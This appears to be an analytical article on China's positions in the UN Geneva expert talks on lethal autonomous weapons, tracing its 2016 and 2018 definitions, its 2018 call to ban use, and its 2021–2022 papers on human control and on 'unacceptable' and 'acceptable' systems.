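# China's positions on lethal autonomous weapons in the Geneva expert talks, 2017–2025

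## The Geneva talks and China's starting position

Lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, are weapons that can find and attack a target without a person choosing it. No treaty deals with them specifically, and states have no agreed definition of them. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all interested states, has met in Geneva to discuss what, if anything, to do about them. China has taken part from the start. Unlike the United States and Russia, it has spoken in favour of a binding international rule on these weapons, but observers disagree about how much such a rule would cover. Much of the disagreement is about the wording of the five characteristics by which China defined LAWS in 2018, the "unacceptable" and "acceptable" categories it proposed in 2022, and its comments up to 2025 on the rolling text (the chair's successive drafts of elements for a possible agreement).

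### The treaty, the expert group and the consensus rule

The GGE works under the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980). The Convention entered into force in December 1983 and has 128 parties. Its main text is mostly procedural, and five separate protocols contain the limits on particular weapons. Evans (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings*, lists the protocols' subjects as fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war.

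Under Article 8 of the Convention, any party may propose a protocol on a new weapon. If a majority of the parties agree, and at least eighteen of them, the UN calls a conference open to all states. The conference may adopt the protocol in the same manner as the Convention itself, which in practice means by consensus. Parties can also add a protocol at a periodic review conference, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995. Each state then decides whether to accept the protocol and is bound only if it does.

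Consensus means that a text passes only if no state formally objects. A state that dislikes a proposed protocol can therefore decline to join it, and can also stop the other parties from adopting it within the CCW. The rule applies even to small matters. At their 2017 meeting, the parties could not agree on a revised agenda and fell back on the old one, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). They also confirmed that the GGE would conduct its work and adopt its reports by consensus.

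The parties set up the GGE at their Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, after three rounds of informal expert meetings. They asked it to examine "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" in light of the Convention's purposes, and to report back. This was a mandate to discuss. The group could recommend a negotiation, but it could not start one, and every recommendation had to survive the consensus rule before it reached the parties. (The mandate for 2024 and 2025 went further and asked for elements of an instrument, though "without prejudging its nature", as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes it.)

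States frustrated by the CCW's consensus rule can negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as groups of governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty.

### What an autonomous weapon is

The most widely used description of an autonomous weapon comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Evans quotes the ICRC as describing a weapon that can select and attack targets "without human intervention". Selecting includes searching for, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes damaging or destroying it.

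A drone sent to look for tanks can be remote-controlled or autonomous. It is remote-controlled if an operator watches the camera feed, picks a tank and fires, however far away the operator is. It is autonomous if it searches by itself, classifies a shape on the ground as a tank and attacks without anyone's approval. An automatic weapon is simpler than either. A landmine, for example, explodes when something presses on it, without searching for a target or identifying what set it off.

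Autonomous weapons are much harder to distinguish from automatic ones than from remote-controlled ones. The ICRC counts some ship and land defence systems already in service as autonomous, whereas Spain, on the opening day of the GGE in 2017, wanted a definition that excluded automated defences for ships and aircraft. The French brigadier Patrick Bezombes, who addressed the group as an expert that week, divided systems into teleoperated, supervised, semi-autonomous and autonomous. He said many countries already used the first three kinds and advised the group to concentrate on the last. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) describes autonomy as a spectrum and notes that its degree can vary between functions of the same weapon. This matters for China's position because a rule on "fully" autonomous weapons could cover a great many systems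 or almost none, depending on where on that spectrum the definition starts.

### The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons

China modelled its first proposal for a rule on LAWS on an existing CCW protocol, the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which the parties adopted in October 1995. The protocol prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with glasses or contact lenses, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. It also forbids parties to transfer such weapons to any state or non-state entity. Parties must take feasible precautions, including training their troops, to avoid blinding people with any other military lasers, such as range-finders, but the protocol does not prohibit incidental blinding from the legitimate use of these lasers.

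The negotiators chose not to include a ban on developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons in the protocol. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), by an ICRC lawyer who followed the negotiations, reports that ten states wanted a ban on production and four spoke against it, arguing that it would need verification and there was no time to negotiate that. The ban on transfer, which Austria pressed for, was added late. The parties separately declared that they recognised the need for a "total prohibition" of the weapons, and the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser it had been about to buy. A ban on use and transfer can therefore end a weapons programme, although this protocol does not require that.

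China engaged late in the negotiation of the laser protocol. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was marketing a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a sales leaflet that advertised its ability to injure the eyes of enemy combatants. Before the conference opened, China had said little except that the meeting should concentrate on landmines, and other governments did not know whether it would support a laser protocol. On the first day of negotiation, its representative said that China was ready to work on the text. China then objected to a German compromise that would have prohibited only *ordering* the use of lasers to blind. On this point it argued for a stricter rule, because the compromise would not cover a soldier who blinded people on his own initiative.

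### China's paper of December 2016

China first stated its views in full in the *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), which is about a page long. The same conference created the GGE.

China's starting position was that states had to agree on definitions before discussing anything else. It wanted them to settle how to measure levels of autonomy, how autonomy differs from automation and remote control, and what part humans play. It asked for a strict definition of the human role and rejected "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as too vague. The United States preferred the first term, and many supporters of a ban had based their case on the second. China offered no alternative definition, though it did ask states to distinguish between offensive and defensive uses and between lethal and non-lethal ones.

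China's legal argument was harsher than its cautious opening. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. China wrote that the ability of LAWS to make the distinction "remains doubtful", that they are incapable of proportionate decisions, and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for their use. It did not think that national weapons reviews, the legal checks a state runs before adopting a new weapon, could solve the problem, because they vary from state to state and their findings are not binding. It therefore concluded that there was a legal gap and supported a binding protocol "on issues related to the use of LAWS", similar to the one on blinding lasers. It also warned that the weapons would make wars cheaper and more frequent.

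The paper does not specify what such a protocol would have prohibited. "Issues related to the use" could mean a ban on all use or only conditions on it. The comparison with blinding lasers suggests a ban on using one narrowly defined kind of weapon, perhaps with a ban on transfer, while states stayed free to develop and produce it and to keep related technologies. That seems the most natural reading, and it fits with China's insistence on settling the definition first. Until a solution was found, China asked states only to exercise caution in using LAWS and not to use them indiscriminately against civilians. It did not ask for a moratorium, which is a little odd given how flatly it had said that the weapons cannot make proportionate decisions. China also saw a use for them in missions too dangerous for people, such as those under nuclear, biological or chemical threat.

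Elsa Kania, a researcher on Chinese military technology, thought the vagueness was at least partly deliberate. In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kania (2018) saw an "apparent preference for optionality" in this paper and its 2018 successor. The text is compatible with that reading, but it is also possible that China had not yet decided what it wanted, at a time when, as it noted, most states denied that such weapons existed.

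### The first GGE session, November 2017

China's ambassador for disarmament affairs in Geneva leads its work on these questions. Fu Cong held the post from about 2015 until 2018, Li Song from around the end of 2018 until early 2023, and Shen Jian from 2023 until at least 2025. Other members of the delegation made many of the interventions. The speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) identifies the Chinese speaker only as "Mr.", so the statements of that November can be attributed only to the delegation.

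The group first convened on 13 November 2017, with 86 countries present, after the parties' unpaid dues, most of them Brazil's, forced the cancellation of an earlier meeting. By the end of the week, 22 states supported a ban, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, called for a new binding treaty. France and Germany proposed a non-binding political declaration, to be followed by a code of conduct. Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a ban.

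China had given few clues about the position it would take. In October, it had told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that countries should respect the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict "while using LAWS", which implies that some use would be lawful. The published extract of that statement does not mention a protocol.

China sounded more urgent in Geneva. Ray Acheson's daily bulletin for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017), summarises two rounds of Chinese remarks on 15 November. The delegation said that autonomous weapons that cannot meet the requirements of humanitarian law should be prohibited, and that national reviews were useful but no substitute for multilateral work. It described a future in which "fearless" machines replace soldiers, governments face less pressure at home against going to war,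 and the line between war and peace blurs. It said states should look for "fundamental solutions", not "interim placebos", and should not build the fence after the sheep have been eaten. But it also said that a treaty made outside the CCW, without the "major players", would be "meaningless".

The following day China was more guarded. Acheson (2017), in *In pursuit of the unizonk*, reports that China supported neither a political declaration nor a code of conduct, and wanted future work to focus on a definition. It complained that some delegates were talking about unicorns while others talked about zebras and donkeys.

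China also asked for changes to the session's draft report. It wanted to delete a paragraph affirming that humanitarian law applies to LAWS. Its stated reason was that the law might rule such weapons out, in which case the paragraph could seem to accept them. Switzerland replied that saying the law applies does not legitimise any weapon. As a fallback, China proposed saying that the development and use of LAWS "should fully comply" with humanitarian law and that states should look further into whether existing law is sufficient. The United States resisted the call for further study as premature. These proposals left room for new law, but China also proposed deleting a paragraph on human-machine interaction, arguing that the detail prejudged later discussion. Austria, Brazil and Ireland wanted to keep that paragraph, and many of the states that favoured a treaty saw human control as the obvious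 basis for one.

Observers had trouble classifying China's position. On 15 November Acheson counted China among eight states reiterating support for a binding ban. Evans later repeated this and added that China saw meaningful human control as incompatible with LAWS. That is hard to reconcile with the 2016 paper, in which China had dismissed meaningful human control as vague. On 16 November Acheson listed China with Japan, Latvia, South Korea, Russia and the United States as unwilling to consider tangible outcomes yet. Wareham likewise put China among the opponents of any action at that stage and left it off the list of 22.

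Wareham's list seems the better guide. China had supported prohibition only conditionally. It said that weapons that cannot comply with the law should be banned, which leaves open whether any particular weapon fails that test. China did support a binding rule, but with requirements that were hard to meet together. States first had to agree on a definition, but the United States thought it too early even to attempt one. The major military powers also had to agree, and several of them opposed a ban. In the meantime, China did not welcome non-binding steps. Supporters of a treaty shared some of these views. Panama also thought a declaration insufficient, and the Non-Aligned Movement said one could not replace binding law, but unlike China, they wanted to start work on the treaty.

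Under the consensus rule, reluctant states could block a decision without winning the argument. Acheson (2017), in *These are the droids we're looking for*, complained that the vast majority wanted some kind of action but could not take it because a minority was opposed. The group recommended another ten days of talks in 2018 under the same mandate, and the parties agreed on 24 November. The programme included human-machine interaction, options for a policy response, and the definitional work China had asked for, now called "characterization". The next session would open on 9 April 2018.

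## The April 2018 paper and the call to ban use

The GGE's second session ran from 9 to 13 April 2018. China submitted a position paper for the session that offered the definition of LAWS it had been urging states to agree on since 2016. China did not speak in the opening exchange of views, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), but it spoke first after the chair when the debate turned to definitions. On the last day, it called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons.

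### The five characteristics

China defined LAWS by five characteristics: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and evolution. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) quote the definition in full in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*. The definition was meant to settle which weapons the talks were about. China did not call weapons with these characteristics "unacceptable" until 2022.

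*Lethality* refers to a "sufficient payload" and means that can kill. This excludes unarmed reconnaissance drones and jammers but covers almost any armed drone or missile. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair’s summary of the discussion* (2018), which does not name states, records that some delegations thought lethality essential to a definition because it was in the group's mandate, while others wanted to examine it further in light of the broader notion of the use of force.

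*Autonomy* means that no person intervenes in or controls what the weapon does "during the entire process of executing a task". The ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon depends only on whether the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. If a pilot steers a drone to a battlefield and the drone then picks and strikes targets without anyone's approval, the ICRC would call that drone autonomous. Under China's wording it may not be, because a person controlled part of the task. China also did not specify when a task begins. Hardly any weapon qualifies if the task begins when someone programs the mission, but a fair number do if it begins at launch.

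*Impossibility of termination* means that "once started there is no way to terminate the device". This characteristic is the easiest to design around, because any weapon with a working abort command falls outside the definition, and a manufacturer can add a stop button without changing how the weapon chooses its targets. China did not require that the operator have time to press the button. Bode and colleagues note that operators of existing systems often have only a brief chance to veto an attack. In April the delegations discussed whether a "stop button" should be part of the definition, and the chair's summary lists this question among the issues the group could leave for later.

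*Indiscriminate effect* means that the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". A weapon that can distinguish a tank from a bus, even unreliably, arguably does not meet this description. International humanitarian law already forbids using weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target, so using a weapon with this characteristic would be unlawful even without a new treaty.

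*Evolution* means that the device learns on its own from its environment and can "expand its functions and capabilities in a way exceeding human expectations". A weapon whose software is trained in advance and then frozen would fall outside the definition. Other states shared some of the underlying concern. Delegations discussed machines that might learn to redefine their own targets, and said that a system must not be able to repurpose itself repeatedly. But the "human expectations" test is hard to apply, because a designer, a commander and a foreign inspector may expect different things of the same machine.

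The scope of the definition depends heavily on whether a weapon must have all five characteristics. Kania read it that way in 2018. China's working paper of 2022, published by the United Nations (2022), repeats the list almost word for word and refers explicitly to weapons with "all of the five characteristics". On that reading, the definition gives these results for three familiar kinds of weapon and one imaginary one:

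| Weapon | Lethality | Autonomy | No termination | Indiscriminate effect | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple anti-personnel landmine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ship-defence gun in automatic mode, which an operator can stop | Yes | Arguable | No | No | No |
| Drone that hunts radar transmitters and has no radio link | Yes | Yes, if the task begins at launch | Yes | No | No |
| Imaginary self-learning robot that attacks only soldiers and has no off switch | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

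None of the four weapons meets China's definition of a LAWS. Of the three familiar ones, the landmine comes closest, even though the definition is meant for advanced weapons. In 2016 China had wanted states to settle how autonomy differs from automation, but its own description of autonomy does not distinguish the two, and only the requirement of evolution excludes mines. The imaginary robot is the more worrying case. Nobody could stop it or predict what it would learn, yet it would fall outside the definition because it can recognise soldiers.

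*Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* describes the result as an "extremely high threshold" and contrasts it with other ban supporters' preference for identifying the weapons by their autonomy and the degree of human control. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, calls the criteria "technologically and logically implausible". Two of them are in tension, because a machine that can teach itself new functions could presumably learn to tell targets apart, and a weapon that attacks regardless of its target has little use for learning.

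A weapon can also break the law without being indiscriminate in China's sense. Gerald Mako makes this point about the 2022 version of the list in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). A system may distinguish civilians from combatants most of the time but fail in cluttered surroundings, or it may recognise its targets well but be unable to judge whether the civilian harm is proportionate. China's definition does not cover these failures, which seem the most likely in practice.

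### The rest of the paper

China also argued in the paper, as quoted by Kania, that human-machine interaction is "conducive to the prevention of indiscriminate killing and maiming" that results from a "breakaway from human control". The chair's summary contains a passage in nearly the same words, followed by a call to clarify meaningful human control and human judgement. China spoke in that debate on 11 April, so the passage probably reflects its statement. If so, China now wanted states to clarify two terms it had dismissed as too vague in 2016, a slight softening of tone.

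China repeated two points about civilians from 2016. It doubted that LAWS were capable of "effectively distinguishing between soldiers and civilians", and it asked states not to use them indiscriminately against civilians. Both points are hard to reconcile with the new definition. If LAWS by definition kill regardless of target, they cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and any use of them is indiscriminate. China seems to have had a wider class of weapons in mind in its comments on civilians than in its definition.

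China was firmer about protecting technology. Its paper stressed the importance of artificial intelligence to development and opposed any predetermined assumptions or conclusions that "may impede the development of AI technology". China was warning the group, which had met to consider limits on weapons, against rules that would also restrict research.

The paper did not call for a treaty. China had supported a binding protocol in 2016, but Kania points out that it now asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms" to LAWS. In the second week of April 2018, a reader comparing the 2016 and 2018 papers could reasonably have concluded that China was backing away from new law.

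### The statement of 13 April

On the last day, delegations debated what the group should do next. China expressed, in the words Kania quotes, a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new CCW protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems".

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) welcomed this the same day, noting that it had never heard China say so before. The campaign asked the delegation what the ban would cover. According to Wareham's account in the campaign's report on the session, China answered that it supported banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development or production.

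The 2016 paper had left open whether China wanted a prohibition or only conditions on use. In the statement, China asked for a prohibition, and it spelled out the limits of that prohibition in its answer to the campaign.

Eighty-four countries attended the session. That week, Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti joined the campaign's list of states calling for a ban, bringing it to 26. China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council on the list, and the only country marked with an asterisk, which showed that its call covered only the use of the weapons. The other four permanent members (France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and Israel explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law. About two dozen other states, mostly European, saw no need for it at that time. But Austria wanted the CCW's parties to agree in November to start negotiating, and a group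 of African states wanted a binding instrument "at the earliest".

The 26 states counted as supporting a ban disagreed about which weapons it should cover. The campaign used the term "fully autonomous weapons" for systems that identify, select and attack targets without meaningful human control. China had just published a much narrower definition and had offered no other. If its statement referred to the same weapons as its paper, China was proposing to ban the use of weapons that no military was known to possess, while many of the other states on the list wanted to stop weapons that were close to deployment. The states made no decisions that week, so they did not have to resolve the difference.

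### What a ban on use would permit

Under a ban on use alone, a state could design, test, build and stockpile fully autonomous weapons and train its troops to operate them. It would break the rule only by using them in war. Whether it could sell them is less clear. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which China has taken as its model since 2016, forbids transfers as well as use, but the published accounts of the April statement mention only use.

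Some treaties go much further than banning use. Parties to the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines may not develop, produce, stockpile or transfer them, and must destroy the stocks they hold. When a war begins, a state that has kept its stocks can break a ban on use immediately, while one that has destroyed them and closed its factories needs time to rearm. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons, but many parties kept arsenals and reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so for them the rule was in effect a promise not to use the weapons first. States did not prohibit development, production and stockpiling until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

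A ban on use can still discourage development, as it did when the US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser in 1995, but this may not hold for autonomous weapons. A laser built to blind people has few other purposes, so there is little reason to keep making one that nobody may fire. The navigation, sensors and target recognition in an autonomous weapon are also useful in weapons that people control, and much of the software has civilian uses. States would keep developing these parts under a ban on use, and might then need little more work to build a fully autonomous weapon.

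The same overlap is the best argument for China's approach. A ban on development would have to separate forbidden research from permitted research that looks almost identical, and governments would fear that their rivals were cheating. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on ways to check claims about AI systems, notes that several great powers already justify developing these weapons by saying that others will if they don't. Such states would give up less under a ban on use, because each could keep a reserve in case the others broke the rule. But a ban on use would not limit the competition to build the weapons, which is awkward for China because it has repeatedly warned that LAWS could set off an uncontrollable arms race.

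Even a ban on use alone would be difficult to verify, because nobody can tell from wreckage whether a person approved the strike. The same drone may be able to attack with or without approval, depending on its software settings. Bode and colleagues discuss a case in Libya, where a UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters without direct human control. Many news outlets described this as the first use of an autonomous weapon in battle. The head of the drone's manufacturer replied that it cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses the button. Outsiders have found it hard to establish who is right.

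That dispute concerned only autonomy. To prove a violation of a ban based on China's definition, investigators would also have to show that nobody could have stopped the drone, that it would have attacked any target, and that it had taught itself functions its makers did not expect. Proving the last point would probably require access to the software before and after the mission. One alternative in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* is to limit physical features of AI-enabled weapons that inspectors can measure, such as range, payload and endurance. Of these, China's definition includes only payload, and its payload criterion excludes very few weapons.

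Without inspections, other governments would have to rely on each state's own legal reviews of its weapons. China has argued since 2016 that these reviews are not enough. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires China, as a party, to carry them out, but Mako observes that China, like other major powers, discloses very little about them.

### Strategic ambiguity or competing interests

Kania published her critique four days after the statement. She argued that China might be keeping its legal position vague on purpose, so that it could side with the supporters of a ban while remaining free to develop the weapons. She noted that on 13 April, the day of China's statement in Geneva, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms and explore new ideas for using swarms in combat. She also cited the 2011 entry for "artificial intelligence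 weapon" in a dictionary of military terms used by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The entry describes a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Such a weapon need not be impossible to stop, and because it distinguishes its targets, it could not be a LAWS under the definition China gave in Geneva.

The contest is good evidence that China meant to go on developing autonomous systems, but China had said openly that its ban would not cover development. A swarm may also fly and coordinate by itself without choosing whom to attack. The dictionary entry is more revealing because it shows that the Chinese military had a category for weapons that find and destroy targets automatically. China's diplomats had proposed a definition of LAWS that left out most of that category. It is therefore hard to believe that China chose such a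 narrow definition for lack of a broader one. This does not prove bad faith, since a state may sensibly want to prohibit less than a technical dictionary describes.

Kania also suggested that China may have supported a ban because it could put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose armed forces are more sensitive to public opinion, with little disadvantage to China. Chinese military writers treat law as an instrument of conflict that can delegitimise an adversary and restrict what it can do. She saw a parallel in cybersecurity, where China had condemned American "hegemonism" while building up its own offensive forces.

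She did not, however, expect the PLA to send uncontrolled robots into battle, because the technology was too unreliable and Chinese commanders, who hesitate to trust even their subordinates with much independence, would want weapons they could control. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, found a similar concern in Chinese military writing. The PLA wants the benefits of autonomy, but the Communist Party insists on absolute control of the PLA. Metcalf also thought it would be surprising if China did not field autonomous weapons once it had solved this problem to its satisfaction. Together, these accounts suggest that China's military had little wish, at least at the time, to use the weapons China proposed to ban.

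The Chinese delegates do not accept that the definition is narrow. Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Ingvild Bode interviewed several of them for a study of China's position, which the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes. The delegates said that rapid technical progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States.

The delegates' argument answers the charge that the definition describes science fiction, but not the complaint that most autonomous weapons fall outside it. Even if machines with no human oversight appear soon, they will not necessarily be impossible to switch off, and progress should make them better at telling targets apart. The argument therefore supports a rule based on the absence of human control, but gives no reason to require the other characteristics as well.

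The delegates' mention of the United States fits Bode and colleagues' explanation for China's support for a ban. After watching the quick defeat of Iraq in 1991 and the later American drone campaigns, many Chinese analysts came to see the United States as the leader in military AI and robotics, and a ban could hold back this stronger rival. On this account, China sincerely fears the weapons, but mainly because other countries might have them.

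Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, give less weight to deliberate strategy than Kania does. They trace the ambivalence in China's position to competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy, each of which produces its own idea of how much human control is appropriate. The narrow definition separates LAWS from the uses of AI that China regards as beneficial.

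It is hard for outsiders to choose between these explanations. China's answer to the campaign counts somewhat against deliberate vagueness, since a government that wanted to stay ambiguous about development could have avoided the question. The protocol also disappeared from the April paper and returned within days, which looks more like imperfect coordination than a plan. However, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, drew on official, military and academic Chinese sources and identified the "strategic use of ambiguity" as one of three defining principles of the domestic debate. Both explanations could be partly true. Ministries that disagree may find a vague text the easiest one to approve, and the government may then find the vagueness useful.

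The group met again from 27 to 31 August 2018. China spoke on every agenda item, and twelve times in the last two days, when delegations argued over the wording of the report. But it did not follow up its April call with a text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists no Chinese working paper for that session. It does list a proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, which China did not co-sponsor. China may have objected to the proposal's scope, which was not limited to use, but it had said in April that it wished to negotiate a protocol, and it left others to propose the negotiation. Bode and colleagues, who observed the GGE's meetings, saw no clear sense of urgency about a binding instrument in the Chinese delegation.

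## Human control and "unacceptable" weapons, 2019–2022

China's 2018 definition of LAWS left out most autonomous weapons, and China had proposed no rules for the rest. From 2019 the delegations in Geneva focused more on what people must do when a weapon selects its own targets. China addressed that subject in a December 2021 position paper. In 2022 it divided autonomous weapons into one category to prohibit and another to regulate.

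### The guiding principles of 2019

In 2018 the GGE drew up ten "possible" guiding principles. In 2019 it removed "possible" and added an eleventh, and the CCW's parties adopted the nonbinding list that November. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin reprint the principles in full in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* and describe how states arrived at them.

Under principle (b), people remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Under principle (c), added in 2019, human-machine interaction should ensure that a weapon's use complies with international law. The amount of interaction needed depends on the weapon's capabilities and the circumstances. Principle (d) requires accountability for developing, deploying and using the weapons, partly by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command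 and control".

These principles set no minimum level of human involvement. An operator who approves every strike would satisfy principle (c), but so, arguably, would thorough testing before deployment without supervision afterwards, since the human-machine interaction may take place at various stages of a weapon's life. Most states wanted "human control" as the standard, but the United States had the term removed as a stand-alone phrase from the GGE's 2019 report, over Brazil's objections. The advocacy group Article 36 (2019) objected that principle (d) played down human rights law by tying accountability to the CCW, which mainly concerns armed conflict.

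China joined the consensus on the principles, but little of what it said about them is on the public record. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) shows that China spoke on the draft conclusions on 20 August 2019, but not what it said. *Areas of Alignment* (2021), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, reports that China also made a submission before the September 2020 meeting, and Reaching Critical Will lists a written Chinese commentary for 2021. China joined the debate on the human element in the use of force in August 2021, but Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) again gives only the order of speakers. The best evidence of China's view is therefore its December 2021 position paper, which uses some of the same vocabulary as the principles.

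### The December 2021 position paper

Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented the paper on 13 December 2021 at the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. According to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, he told the conference that countries, "especially great powers", should show restraint in developing AI weapons.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) covers military AI in general and does not mention LAWS, the five characteristics or a ban. Its most important sentence for the Geneva talks is in a paragraph on technological security, where China wrote that weapons "must be under human control" and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". The demand for suspension is a little softer than the absolute demand for human control, since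 a state could make efforts and fail.

China also wanted "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life, training for operators, and an accountability mechanism with humans as "the final subject of responsibility". These positions are close to principles (b) and (c), and neither China nor the principles specified how much interaction was necessary. China had once rejected "meaningful human control" as vague, but it now used "human control" without defining it.

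Metcalf cites a description of such documents as "more aspirational than actionable" and finds that they reveal little about how the PLA views military ethics. That seems fair for most of the paper, but within eight months China had made the sentence on control and suspension its test of an acceptable weapon.

The conference achieved little beyond a new mandate for the GGE. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023) quotes the mandate's instruction to consider possible measures, "taking into account the example of existing protocols within the Convention". This wording suited China, whose model was the laser protocol.

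### The 2022 working paper: lethality and the chain of attack

The GGE's first session of 2022 opened less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia objected to the arrangements, and the chair had to turn the session into an informal meeting. Delegations submitted ten papers that year. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) was one of four submitted shortly before the second session, in July.

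Paragraphs 1 to 4 set out general views on military AI. China wrote that LAWS can be "a tool to maintain national security" as well as a humanitarian concern. This makes little sense under the 2018 definition, by which LAWS kill regardless of target and nobody can stop them. In paragraph 5, China proposed that the GGE focus on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload", a much larger group than the 2018 definition covered. The five characteristics, which had defined the whole subject in 2018, now defined only the weapons China proposed to ban. A drone with a working off switch, for example, had been outside China's definition, but in 2022 China accepted that states should regulate it.

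China insisted in paragraph 6 that the talks cover only lethal weapons, and argued that including others would be contrary to the goal of the CCW. Bruun reports in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that India, Israel and Russia had taken a similar position in 2021, while most delegations replied that non-lethal autonomous weapons could also violate humanitarian law. China's argument is hard to reconcile with the CCW's laser protocol, which prohibits a weapon because of the injury it causes to survivors.

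Paragraphs 7 and 9 concern the "killing chain", the steps from looking for a target to attacking it, which China listed as observation, orientation, decision and action. China argued that a weapon with autonomy "at certain links" need not cause indiscriminate harm, and that general prohibitions or restrictions could therefore weaken legitimate defence and even peaceful uses of technology.

The argument works well for observation. If software picks out vehicles in a video feed and an officer decides which to attack, the officer can catch the software's mistakes. The argument is much weaker for decision and action, because when software handles both, no person is left to correct an error. China also cited reconnaissance drones in paragraph 7 as a case where autonomy lies outside the killing chain and so raises no humanitarian concerns, yet in paragraph 9 it named observation as part of that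 chain. An unarmed drone can contribute to an unlawful strike if it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

Paragraph 8 lists distinctions for the GGE to draw. Most date from 2016, but the one between anti-equipment and anti-personnel weapons was not in that year's paper. The ICRC and several states wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. China asked the group only to distinguish between the two kinds of weapon, and did not use the distinction in its own categories.

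### Two categories

In paragraph 10, China proposed to "prohibit the unacceptable parts and regulate the acceptable parts", adding that this would not settle the definition of LAWS. Paragraph 11 lists the same five characteristics of unacceptable systems as in 2018. In paragraph 12, China suggested that states "could consider" following the laser protocol and work towards a legal instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems". It also asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, which suggests it knew these two characteristics were hard to apply.

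In April 2018 China had called for a ban only on use, but the words "to prohibit such weapons systems" do not include that limit. In the paper, China gave no reason for the change, and Ray Acheson's reports from 25 and 27 July 2022 do not record one. China may have decided to support a ban on development and production as well. But the laser protocol prohibits only use and transfer, so a treaty modelled on it could still leave states free to develop the weapons. The wording fits both readings, so it does not show that China had given up the limit.

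Under paragraph 13, acceptable systems may have "a high degree of autonomy" but must be "always under human control". China explained this to mean that people can use the systems reliably and suspend them at any time, and that the systems comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. A person need not approve each attack. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, describes this as closer to supervision "on the loop", in which a person watches and can step in, than to direct approval of each targeting decision.

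Paragraphs 14 and 15 deal with how to regulate acceptable systems. China recommended risk reduction, training, "self-restraint" in research and development, and shared ethical norms, but said each country should "decide on their own specific measures and implementation mechanism". China's 2016 objection to national weapons reviews applies equally to these measures, which would govern the great majority of autonomous weapons. At the July session, Stop Killer Robots made this objection to national best practices in general, warning of "substantial disparities" in how states would interpret and apply them.

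### A munition that hunts vehicles

A hypothetical small armed drone circles over a battlefield, finds military vehicles by itself and dives into them. Its software does not change after it leaves the factory. An operator can call it back by radio until it strikes.

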